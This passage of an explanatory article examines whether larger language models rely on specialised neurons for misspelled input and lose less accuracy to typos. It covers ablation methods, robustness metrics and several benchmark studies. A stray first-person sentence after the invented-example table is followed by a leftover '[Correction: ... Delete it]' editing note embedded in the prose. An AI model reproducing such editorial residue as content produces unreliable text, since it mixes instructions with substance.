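# Specialised neurons and robustness to misspelled input as language models grow

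## What is measured when small and large models are compared

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field have found individual neurons and attention heads that each seem to do one particular job, and they have proposed that some of them handle misspelled words.

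Small models take less compute to analyse, but findings about them may not hold in larger ones. A larger model might lose less accuracy when its input contains typos, and it might also depend less on any one specialised part. Either could be true without the other. Outside researchers can switch off parts only in models whose weights the developer has published, so the evidence comes mainly from open models of about 70 million to 72 billion parameters.

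### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model receives text as tokens (whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks) rather than letters. A separate program with a fixed vocabulary, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens and gives each its number in the vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each number, called the token's embedding. Most common words have their own token, but a typo can make the tokeniser split them. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the tokeniser encodes "young" as one token but cuts "youneg" into "you" and "neg". Neither piece has the embedding of "young", so the input is already altered when it reaches the first layer, and any correction has to happen inside the network.

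In these tests, a stray letter both misspells a word and increases the number of tokens. A tokeniser's vocabulary also allows correctly spelled words to be split in unusual ways, such as "young" into "y" and "oung". Tsuji and colleagues also ran their models on words split this way, to separate the response to misspelling from the response to an unusual split.

After the embedding, the model keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets out the update in two steps, which in simplified notation are:

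x ← x + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ

x ← x + m

x is the residual stream at one position, h₁ to hₖ are the outputs of the layer's attention heads at that position, and m is the output of its feed-forward network, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions, for instance from "you" to "neg". The MLP applies the same function at every position separately. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found that in Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, attention in layer 1 carries a signal from the earlier pieces of a word, and the MLP of the same layer combines it with the embedding at the current position.

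A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one entry of the vector in the middle of an MLP. In the models that *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) examines, the MLP computes

a = σ(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x), and then m = W₃a

where the W are matrices of parameters, σ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of a are the neurons. Since the last step is linear, each neuron adds its own activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, and setting the activation to zero removes exactly that contribution. Other authors use the word for other things. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, mean the 768 entries of a word's representation between layers, and some work on attention means values inside the heads. "We removed 500 neurons" can therefore describe quite different operations.

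A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent feature of the text, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. If that is right, the effect of size is hard to predict without measuring it, because a larger model could give more features their own neuron, or it could use the extra neurons to represent more features, leaving its neurons as polysemantic as before.

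Researchers often describe where in a model they found something by using the four stages of inference proposed in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy, with middle layers mattering least, but intervening on the first layer was catastrophic at every size. From this and other evidence, they suggest that early layers merge neighbouring tokens into words and names (detokenization), and that the layers up to about the midpoint build features of meaning from the context (feature engineering). In their account, many components then jointly turn those features into candidates for the next token (prediction ensembling), and the last layers suppress what does not fit (residual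 sharpening, or "residual calibration" in the conference version). The boundaries are approximate, and a single layer may take part in more than one stage.

### Switching parts off

To ablate a component is to run the model with the component's output replaced by something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of texts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. For example, a neuron whose activation always sits between 2.9 and 3.1 carries almost no information, but setting it to zero shifts the residual stream by an amount that never occurred in training, and that alone may well make the model perform worse.

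The value used to replace a neuron's activation can change which of two models appears more robust. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the neurons in the attention layers of OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B. When they fixed each neuron at its most frequent value, OPT lost 10.5 points of next-token accuracy and Mistral lost 8.8. When they inserted activations from randomly chosen tokens, OPT lost 27.5 points and Mistral lost about 34. Comparing two models from different developers can't establish the effect of size, but a study that used only one of these methods would have missed the reversal.

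Activation patching is a more targeted relative of ablation: one copies an activation from one run of the model into another. With typos it could go like this. Run the model on the definition "a young swan", for which the right answer is "cygnet", and store its activations. Run it again on "a youneg swan" and overwrite one activation with its stored counterpart. If "cygnet" comes back, the patched activation was sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Noising goes the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and tests whether an activation was necessary. (For typos there is the further nuisance that the two inputs may differ in length, so the experimenter has to decide which position corresponds to which.)

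Denoising and noising can give different results for the same components. Restoring one of two components does nothing if the model needs both, while corrupting one does nothing if either is enough. The second case makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. If large models have more redundant components, or if later components make up for a lost one (self-repair), noising and ablation will find less in large models even where the specialised components are still present and working.

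Every ablation also needs a baseline, since removing anything from a network may do some harm. The usual baseline is a random control, which ablates the same number of randomly chosen components. This control is useful but imperfect, because neurons picked for their strong response to typos are likely to have larger activations than random ones. Zeroing larger activations disturbs the residual stream more, whatever the neurons' function.

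Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built a stricter control for image classifiers. They removed one block of a network by mean ablation. In a separate run, they added a disturbance of the same magnitude at the same place, but shuffled its entries so that it was unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest version of MambaVision, the two reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. In DeiT-Small, another image model, removing the block reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled disturbance did, so the test can detect when a block's content matters. Over ten shuffles of one block, the loss in accuracy varied by 0.10 to 0.24 points, which is a reason to distrust any study that uses a single random draw.

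An ablation that does no harm is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the ablated neurons. In a multilingual version of the language model BERT, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 entries in layer 2 without changing the output. When they zeroed the 50 entries that differed most between masculine and feminine words in Spanish, errors occurred in only 1 per cent of cases, even though the model was using those entries. Pushing the same 50 towards the values typical of the other gender produced errors in 49 per cent of cases, and most of those were the right word in the wrong gender.

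When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the effects of removing each block alone. A large model may therefore depend heavily on a group of components even when no single one seems to matter.

### The formulas, and a case where they disagree

Let C be a model's accuracy on clean input and N its accuracy on the same input with noise such as typos. Let C′ and N′ be the same two accuracies after an ablation. Then:

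- robustness gap = C − N
- relative degradation = (C − N) / C
- ablation effect = C − C′ on clean input, N − N′ on noisy input
- typo-specific effect = (N − N′) − (C − C′)

The typo-specific effect can be rearranged as (C′ − N′) − (C − N), the amount by which the ablation widens the robustness gap. This is the quantity for judging a claim to have found neurons for typos. A set of neurons whose removal lowers scores by 15 points on both misspelled and clean text matters a great deal to the model's performance, but its typo-specific effect is zero. A controlled version subtracts the typo-specific effect of a random set of the same size.

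This quantity is also noisy because it combines four accuracies. At around 90 per cent accuracy on 1,000 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly one point, and the combination would have a standard error of about two points if the four errors were independent. Using the same questions in every condition reduces that error, though usually not to zero. A difference of about one point between two models is therefore hard to distinguish from chance.

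In an invented example, a small model's score falls from 80 to 60 per cent when typos are added to its input, and a large model's falls from 95 to 80 per cent.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy with typos | 60% | 80% |
| Robustness gap | 20 points | 15 points |
| Relative degradation | 25% | 15.8% |
| Errors per 100 questions | 20, then 40 (doubled) | 5, then 20 (quadrupled) |
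| Odds of a correct answer | 4 to 1, then 1.5 to 1 | 19 to 1, then 4 to 1 |

The same four accuracies can show robustness improving or worsening with model size, depending on the measure. The gap between accuracy on clean and misspelled input is a quarter smaller in the large model, and the relative degradation is smaller too. But typos double the small model's errors and quadruple the large one's, and they cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 2.7 in the small model and 4.75 in the large one.

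I do not think any of these measures is right for every purpose, but we can choose between them once the purpose is fixed.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and in the first person. Delete it; the text continues here.]

The best measure depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a model for users who type carelessly needs only the accuracy with typos, and the large model scores higher on that. Someone asking whether the large model handles typos as well as it handles everything else should compare its error rates with and without them. But the ratio of those rates can make a small drop in accuracy look large, since a fall from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent multiplies the errors by five. It is safest to publish accuracy both with and without typos, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

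Ablation effects raise the same difficulty. Kousar and Zia found that removing a block lowered MambaVision's score by 0.11 to 0.34 points on average, against 2.1 in Swin-T, a third image model. The part of the drop that depended on content was close to zero points in MambaVision and reached 1.0 in Swin-T, but it made up a comparable share of the total drop in both. Likewise, if an ablation barely affects a large language model's score, the typo-specific effect will tend to be small, however specialised the ablated neurons are.

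### Choices that create or hide a trend

A comparison of small and large models can depend on whether the experimenter ablates a fixed share or a fixed number of neurons. If a small model has 100,000 neurons, a large one has a million, and each has 300 that deal with typos, ablating the top 0.1 per cent removes 100 neurons from the small model and 1,000 from the large. That is at most a third of the small model's typo neurons but possibly all of the large one's, so the large model looks more dependent on them even though both have 300. If the large model instead has 3,000 typo neurons, ablating a fixed 300 could remove all of the small model's but only a tenth of the large one's, and the large model looks robust. Tsuji and colleagues ablated a fixed 0.5 per cent. Plotting damage against the number of neurons removed, with a random control at each point, would avoid having to guess how the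 number of typo neurons changes with model size.

Layers pose the same problem. Lad and colleagues list 16 layers for Llama 3.2 1B and 48 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, so deleting one layer removes three times as large a share of the layers in the Llama model.

Accuracy is also an insensitive measure near its limits. A model picks the answer with the highest score, or logit, so an ablation affects accuracy only if it changes which answer scores highest. Suppose an ablation lowers the correct answer's logit by one unit in both a small and a large model. If the correct answer was ahead by half a unit in the small model and by three units in the large one, only the small model now gets the question wrong, although the internal damage is the same in both. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the difference in logits between right and wrong answers for exploratory work. A small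 model that is already close to guessing can also look robust, because it has little accuracy left to lose.

The test questions may differ too. Tsuji and colleagues started with 62,643 pairs of words and definitions and kept, separately for each model, the pairs for which it assigned the correct word the highest likelihood. Every model therefore starts with the same clean accuracy, but that accuracy is the maximum, 100 per cent, and each model is tested on a different set of questions. Using only questions that all models answer correctly would give them the same test, but an easier one. The placement of the typos introduces a subtler bias. The experimenters put them into the words that mattered most for the answer, as measured with the smallest model that has the same tokeniser. If a larger model relies on other words, the typos are a weaker attack on it.

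Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Lad and colleagues counted neurons that raise or lower the probability of particular next tokens, and found them several times denser in the best Phi models, which have at most 2.7 billion parameters, than in GPT-2 and Pythia models of similar size. They did not isolate the cause, but it cannot be parameter count, because the models were of similar size. Numerical precision can also vary with size. Tsuji and colleagues ran their two largest models in a 16-bit format and the others in 32-bit. Comparisons within one family are safer than comparisons across families, and safest where the developer trained every size on the same data, as EleutherAI did with Pythia.

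## How much accuracy models of different sizes lose to typos

Any explanation of how neurons or attention heads handle typos has to fit how much accuracy models lose, and whether larger models lose less. Measuring this takes only a set of questions, a way of adding typos and models of several sizes. The studies that have done it cover models from 135 million to 235 billion parameters, but most of the figures by size come from models below 14 billion. In all of them, typos lower accuracy at every model size. It is less clear whether larger models lose less, and results differ partly because some losses are given in points and others in percentages.

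### An early claim for scale

Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, concluded that larger models suffer less from the problems that tokenisation creates. Most of their evidence came from spelling tasks, in which models had to unscramble words, count the letters in a word and find the strings of letters that two words share. Llama 3 70B generally did better on these tasks than Llama 3 8B. It was also better at identifying theorems written in the typesetting language LaTeX, scoring 62 per cent against the smaller model's 42 when the prompt held no worked examples. But that test has only 54 problems, and two GPT-3 models with 6 and 200 billion parameters scored 34 and 32 per cent on it.

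Some spelling scores also depended heavily on the prompt. Llama 3 8B scored 0 per cent at counting letters with no examples in the prompt and 81 per cent with three, so the zero was probably due more to the answer format than to difficulty with counting letters.

A model that gets better at spelling puzzles may still lose just as much accuracy to typos. Chai and colleagues tested the effect of typos separately, on exam questions (MMLU), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). They either shuffled letters within words or inserted, deleted and replaced characters at random. The random edits lowered performance more than the shuffling, and "all models experienced evident performance degradation, regardless of the parameter sizes". They plotted these results but did not calculate the loss for each model size. The paper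 therefore does not show that larger models lose fewer points or a smaller share of their accuracy to typos, although readers could easily take its summary to mean both.

### Keyboard typos in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, calculated the accuracy loss by model size, using typos closer to the ones people make. Their generator, MulTypo, adds typos to a text at a chosen rate, where 10 per cent means one typo for every ten words.

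For each typo the program first picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. A typo is therefore 1.5 times as likely to land in a nine-letter word as in a four-letter one. It then picks a letter. The first letter has weight 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between, so in "young" the typo lands on the g twice as often as on the o and never on the y. Last, it picks one of four edits:

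- replacing the letter with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard ("younh")
- inserting a neighbouring letter after it ("youngh")
- deleting it ("youn")
- swapping two adjacent letters, but only if a touch typist would use different hands for them ("yougn")

Insertion has a probability of 15.25 per cent and the other three typo types have 28.25 per cent each, because studies of typing found that insertions are rarer. After each typo, the program halves the changed word's weight, which spreads the errors out. It never changes numbers, whether written as digits or words, because a typo there could change the right answer.

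Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether MulTypo's output looked natural. In English, people accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences, compared with 4.8 for a naive version that made the same four kinds of edit but ignored the keyboard. Arabic was the only language in which MulTypo did no better than the naive version.

The languages are Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, English, French, Georgian, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian and Tamil, though no task covers all of them. The five tasks are deciding whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), reading comprehension (Belebele), exam questions (MMMLU), school mathematics (MGSM, with Arabic and Hindi added) and translation (Flores200). The typos were only in the question or text, not in the instructions. Each prompt included three worked examples.

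Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models from three families: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, and OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI trained mainly on English. They tested three sizes from each family, each before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The comparison by size uses the nine instruction-tuned models at a typo rate of 10 per cent, with results averaged over tasks and languages. Zhao and colleagues published the scores with typos and the relative drops, and the other two columns are calculated from these.

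| Model | Clean score | Score with typos | Relative drop | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 23.8 | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.4 | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.4 | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 18.0 | 16.3 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31.7 | 29.2 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 38.5 | 36.8 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5 | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.5 | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
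| Qwen3 8B | 50.0 | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

The relative drop in accuracy clearly shrinks as Gemma models get larger. The trend is somewhat weaker for OLMo, with most of the improvement between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Qwen shows no such trend, since its smallest and largest models have the same relative drop and the middle one does worst.

No model family loses steadily fewer accuracy points to typos as its models get larger. Gemma 3 12B loses about as many as Gemma 3 1B, OLMo 2 13B about as many as OLMo 2 1B, and Qwen3 8B more than Qwen3 1.7B. The relative drop, which is the points lost divided by the score on clean input, shrinks in Gemma almost entirely because the clean score is 2.6 times as high in the largest model as in the smallest.

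An equal loss in points is a better result for a larger model, because the smallest models have little accuracy to lose, so size may still help. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent on XNLI and 25 per cent on each of the two multiple-choice tasks, or roughly 17 points in an even average of the five tasks. OLMo 2 1B scores 18.0, barely above that. After subtracting 17 points from every clean score, Gemma's loss falls from about a third of the remainder in the smallest model to about a twentieth in the largest. This correction is rough, because a model that fails to answer in the right format can score below guessing.

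The differences in points between sizes are also small compared with the noise. Gemma's average English score across its sizes was 56.4 on clean text and 57.5 with typos. Typos are unlikely to have helped, so such an average can probably be off by about a point. Differences between languages are larger than this error. Gemma lost 6.8 points in Russian, and Qwen lost 6.7 in Bengali compared with 3.5 in English.

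The choice of typos can matter even more. On school mathematics in four languages, Gemma 3 4B scored 53.8 with MulTypo's errors at a rate of 10 per cent and 46.9 with the naive ones. At 70 per cent, it scored 38.8 with MulTypo's errors, 12.0 with the naive ones and 16.4 with typos taken from Wikipedia's edit history. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with keyboard-like errors because they have seen such errors in training. The table above applies to fairly mild typos, and the model sizes might rank differently with more frequent or more unusual ones.

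Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that size does not guarantee robustness, but in their results that larger models are more robust. The table supports the first statement when the loss of accuracy is measured in points, and the second when it is measured as a relative drop in Gemma and OLMo.

They also tested Qwen3 on harder problems that require long chains of reasoning. These were the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in five languages. Accuracy fell as the typo rate rose for nearly every model and language. The 8B model held up better than the smaller ones, and this advantage was clearer than on the easier tasks. But with 60 problems per language, each problem changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of more than six points.

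### Smaller losses in accuracy, but not in confidence

Tests in French give better evidence that larger models can lose fewer points of accuracy. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) covers six models from two families, using text altered in three ways, each at low and high intensity. At high intensity, the average loss ranged from 0.63 to 1.79 points, and the larger models in both families lost less. Larger models usually also have higher accuracy on clean text, so their relative loss would normally be smaller too. Of the three kinds of change, keyboard typos reduced accuracy the most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points depending on the model.

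Typos also made the models' probabilities worse, as measured by two scores for which lower is better. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth. Larger models did not consistently do better on these scores. Gemma 3 27B lost less accuracy at the high intensity of keyboard typos than at the low one, but its NLL went up.

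One possible reason is that large models give the right answer a wider margin over the alternatives, so a typo, like an ablation, can lower that answer's probability without changing which answer ranks first. In that case, the large model's better accuracy would be due more to its wider margin on clean text than to being better at recovering the misspelled word. But NLL also rises sharply when a model is confident and wrong, so a few such answers from a large model could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing these explanations would require the margins for individual questions, with and without typos.

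*LANTERN* (2026), another benchmark of noisy input, found no clear correlation between size and robustness overall. On MMLU, larger models of the same version tended to be slightly more robust. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, Phi-4 dropped the most, by 9.79 per cent, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly. A model that small may well be close to guessing on MuSR, in which case its robustness there means little.

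### Typos inside Korean syllables

Comparisons within a model family are more reliable when the test is large. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) used KMMLU, a set of 35,030 four-choice questions from Korean examinations. Korean writing groups its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks. For instance, ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ form the block 감 ("gam"). If a typist misses the last key, the result is 가 ("ga"), which is also a valid syllable, so nothing looks wrong. Pressing the keys in the wrong order can leave loose letters, as in ㄱㅁㅏ.

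Lee and Lee made four kinds of typo within syllables: replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, dropping the final consonant, repeating a letter and swapping letters. A fifth kind deleted the spaces between words. They applied each kind separately to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the syllables (or spaces) in the question and left the answer choices unchanged. To check that the errors were realistic, they compared their categories with a corpus of about 730,000 errors from Korean typing and voice input. The categories covered 96.2 per cent of those errors.

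The four models Lee and Lee tested include two sizes of LG's EXAONE 3.5, with 2.4 and 7.8 billion parameters. They also ran the models on HRM8K, a set of 8,011 mathematics problems that require a worked-out answer rather than a letter choice. On both tests, they tried a second prompt that mentioned possible typos and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The losses below are calculated from their published accuracies and are averages over the four kinds of typo within syllables and all five densities.

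| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Gap in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU, direct answer | EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9% | 2.7 | 6.3% |
| | EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2% | 3.8 | 8.0% |
| KMMLU, with reasoning | EXAONE 2.4B | 45.2% | 3.1 | 6.9% |
| | EXAONE 7.8B | 49.7% | 3.1 | 6.2% |
| HRM8K, direct answer | EXAONE 2.4B | 31.5% | 5.6 | 17.7% |
| | EXAONE 7.8B | 37.7% | 5.0 | 13.3% |
| HRM8K, with reasoning | EXAONE 2.4B | 36.5% | 6.1 | 16.6% |
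| | EXAONE 7.8B | 45.4% | 6.1 | 13.4% |

When the models answered KMMLU directly, the larger one lost more accuracy, both in points and in relative terms. The difference was greatest for swapped letters, which lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for the 7.8B model and 3.5 for the 2.4B model. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because average accuracy changed by at most 0.07 points when Lee and Lee regenerated all the typos at random. But random guessing would score 25 per cent on this test, and the two models lost nearly equal shares of their accuracy above that level, about 16 per cent for the small model and 17 per cent for the large one.

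On the mathematics problems, where guesses are rarely correct, the larger model lost slightly fewer points and a clearly smaller share of its accuracy. With reasoning, the two sizes lost the same number of points on both tests. Lee and Lee conclude that more parameters do not make a model more robust to these typos. That is a fair conclusion for KMMLU with direct answers, but their HRM8K results weakly suggest the opposite, and they compared only one pair of models.

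Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on text with typos in all four models. It usually raised accuracy on clean text by at least as much, so it did little to narrow the gap between the two. In A.X-3.1-Light, a Korean model from SK Telecom, it raised accuracy on clean KMMLU questions by 7.6 points, from 49.5 to 57.1 per cent, and accuracy on questions with typos inside syllables by 5.9 to 6.4 points. A prompt that warned of typos but still asked for an immediate answer did not reliably help.

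Lee and Lee then tested the typos on two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both lost accuracy, and typos within syllables again lowered it more than missing spaces did. They infer that scale is not the problem, but their results show only that a loss remains at 235 billion parameters. The loss could still be smaller than in a 4-billion-parameter model of the same family.

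Lee and Lee also tested whether typos put a model into a distinct internal state or into the same state as when it gets any question wrong. Using 176 general-knowledge questions, they recorded the vector at the last token after every layer and picked the layer that best separated clean from misspelled questions, which was layer 9 or 10 in three models and layer 18 in Qwen3-4B. At that layer, they drew one direction from the average of the correctly answered clean questions to the average of the wrongly answered ones. They drew a second from the same starting point to the average of the misspelled questions. The misspelled questions lay away from the first direction whether or not the model answered them correctly. This is weak evidence on its own, because the misspelled questions were used to define the second direction, so some shift along it was bound to appear unless the two directions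 coincided.

In a second, stronger test, they trained a simple linear classifier to recognise misspelled input from three of the four kinds of typo, then tested it on the fourth kind, using different questions from KMMLU. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random misspelled question as more typo-like than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). The averages ranged from 0.905 to 0.943 across the models, and from 0.79 to 0.85 even when only 5 per cent of syllables had typos. The two EXAONE models scored 0.924 and 0.937, so typos were at least as detectable in the larger model as in the smaller one.

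The classifier may be responding to unusual tokens rather than to misspelling. Unlike Tsuji and colleagues, Lee and Lee did not include a control in which correctly spelled words were split in odd ways. Even if a classifier can detect typos from a model's activations, the model may not use that information.

### Large differences between models of the same size

In the comparisons within families, going from the smallest to the largest model changed the accuracy lost to typos by a point or two. Models of about the same size can differ by far more. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters. Intent classification means choosing the label that fits a request, such as "alarm_set" for "Set an alarm for 7am". For the typo test, they randomly substituted,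 inserted and deleted characters in 500 voice-assistant requests from MASSIVE, a dataset with 60 possible labels.

They then looked at the 28 models that scored at least 30 per cent on clean text. Typos were the most damaging change they tried. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation had almost no effect. They give the loss for four of the models in the paper's text. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

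| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss in points | With typos | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 57.3% | 11% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% | 50% |

Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy of all the models but lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, so clean accuracy did not predict robustness. Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B for users who make many typos. However, the two models end up about one point apart on input with typos, because Qwen2-7B started so much higher. On 500 requests, that difference is too small to show which model is more accurate.

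The factor of nine is fragile as well. Ganesh and colleagues drew the typos only once, and each loss may have a standard error of up to about two points. If Qwen2.5-7B really loses 3 points rather than 1.3, the factor falls from nine to four. A difference of ten points between the two losses is much harder to put down to chance. (There is a further oddity: losses on 500 requests should come in steps of 0.2 points, and none of the four does. The clean and misspelled scores may not come from exactly the same requests, so the accuracies with typos in the table are approximate.)

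The DeepSeek model's 25.9-point loss is harder to interpret. DeepSeek trained the model to reason before answering, but Ganesh and colleagues limited every model to 20 tokens of output. They found that a smaller model of the same kind scored zero because its reasoning used all 20 tokens. If typos make the 7B version reason for longer before it names a label, some of its loss comes from the limit.

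Ganesh and colleagues' findings on model size mainly concern clean text. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.632 on their combined measure, higher than every 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, the best of which scored 0.600. They conclude that scale alone does not reliably predict performance. They do not break down the losses from typos by size, so it is unclear from their study whether the gap shrinks in points or in relative terms. Their results do show that losses vary widely among models of similar size, since all four models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

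Training is therefore a more likely explanation than size for most of the variation between models. It is less certain that newer generations are generally more robust. The only two generations compared directly on misspelled input here are Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, on one task with one random set of typos. Zhao and colleagues tested a single generation of each family, so their results can't separate the effect of generation from that of family. *LANTERN* tentatively attributes the differences to the quality of the training data, but it infers this from the lack of a trend with size and did not vary the data. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which changed the names and numbers in mathematics problems rather than the spelling, also found no consistent effect of size across families. In that study, Gemini 3.0 Flash was more robust than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

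Instruction tuning does not seem to make models more robust to typos. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models often lost at least as many points to typos as the untuned ones.

The tokeniser is another possible cause. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise than those that use smaller pieces, where a wrong character changes the split less. Developers can change the tokeniser between generations, so a newer model might lose less accuracy to typos without being any better at repairing them.

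## Neurons that respond to typos in ten models from 1 to 32 billion parameters

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model that can handle misspellings such as "youneg" has specialised neurons for them or uses the same neurons as for other text. Tsuji and colleagues looked for such specialised neurons in ten open models from three families: Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1, 3 and 8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (3, 7, 14 and 32 billion). They ranked every neuron by how much more active it was on misspelled text than on correctly spelled text, set the top 0.5 per cent to zero and measured how much performance fell. The drop tended to be smaller in the larger models. But in most of the ten, performance fell at least as much on correctly spelled text as on misspelled text, so it is doubtful that these neurons specialise in typos.

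### A dictionary in reverse

The model reads a definition, such as "a young swan", and has to supply the word it defines, "cygnet". The definitions come from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Tsuji and colleagues wanted a task that depends almost entirely on vocabulary, because questions that need reasoning vary in difficulty and could hide the effect of the typos.

Selecting the definitions that each model answered most confidently, as described earlier, left 5,000 for each Gemma and Qwen model and 1,000 for each Llama model, because the smallest Llama model could not supply more. These are about 8 per cent of WordNet's 62,643 pairs for Gemma and Qwen, and less than 2 per cent for Llama. Models with the same tokeniser share as many definitions as possible, though the size of the overlap is unpublished.

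Each definition has three versions:

- clean: "a young swan", which the tokeniser cuts into "a / young / swan"
- typo: "a youneg swan", cut into "a / you / neg / swan"
- split: the correct spelling again, but cut into "a / y / oung / swan", so that it has as many tokens as the typo version

The split version controls for neurons that help reassemble words from pieces, whether or not the spelling is right. The match is imperfect because "you" is a common word that may mislead the model in a way that "y" does not.

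Each typo inserts one random letter or digit into an important word. If all characters were equally likely, more than a quarter of the typos put a digit inside a word, as in "s5wan", which is probably rare in real typing. Some of the neurons that respond to these typos may therefore be responding to digits inside words.

A single typo lowered accuracy by 14, 7 and 5 points in the Gemma models, from smallest to largest. In the same order, the Llama models lost 31, 10 and 6 points, and the Qwen models lost 8, 8, 5 and 4. In the multilingual tests by Zhao and colleagues, no family's losses shrank so steadily with model size. The way Tsuji and colleagues chose the questions may explain part of this trend. A larger model probably has a wider margin on its 5,000 best definitions than a smaller model has on its own 5,000, so a typo has to disrupt the larger model more to change its answer.

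Some definitions also nearly contain the answer. In one Gemma 9B error that Tsuji and colleagues print, the definition of "Gazania" includes the name itself, misspelled as "Gazanjia", and the model answered "gaillardia". In another, the model was given "make f0lat or flatter" and answered "flatter" instead of "flatten". Choosing definitions by the model's confidence may well favour such cases, which test whether the model can copy or adapt a spelling more than whether it can recover the meaning of a misspelled word.

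### Scoring the neurons

The score comes from work on a different fault. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that make a model repeat itself. They took each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens after a text starts to repeat and subtracted its average over the 30 tokens before. Tsuji and colleagues, whose team includes Hiraoka, applied the same idea to typos. For a neuron n and a dataset X,

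s(n, X) = average over the texts x in X of [average activation of n over the positions in Mₓ]

Δ(n) = s(n, typo) − max( s(n, clean), s(n, split) )

Mₓ contains the tokens of the word chosen for the typo and the position from which the model predicts the answer. In the typo version of the example, these are "you", "neg" and the apostrophe just before "cygnet". In the clean version they are "young" and the apostrophe.

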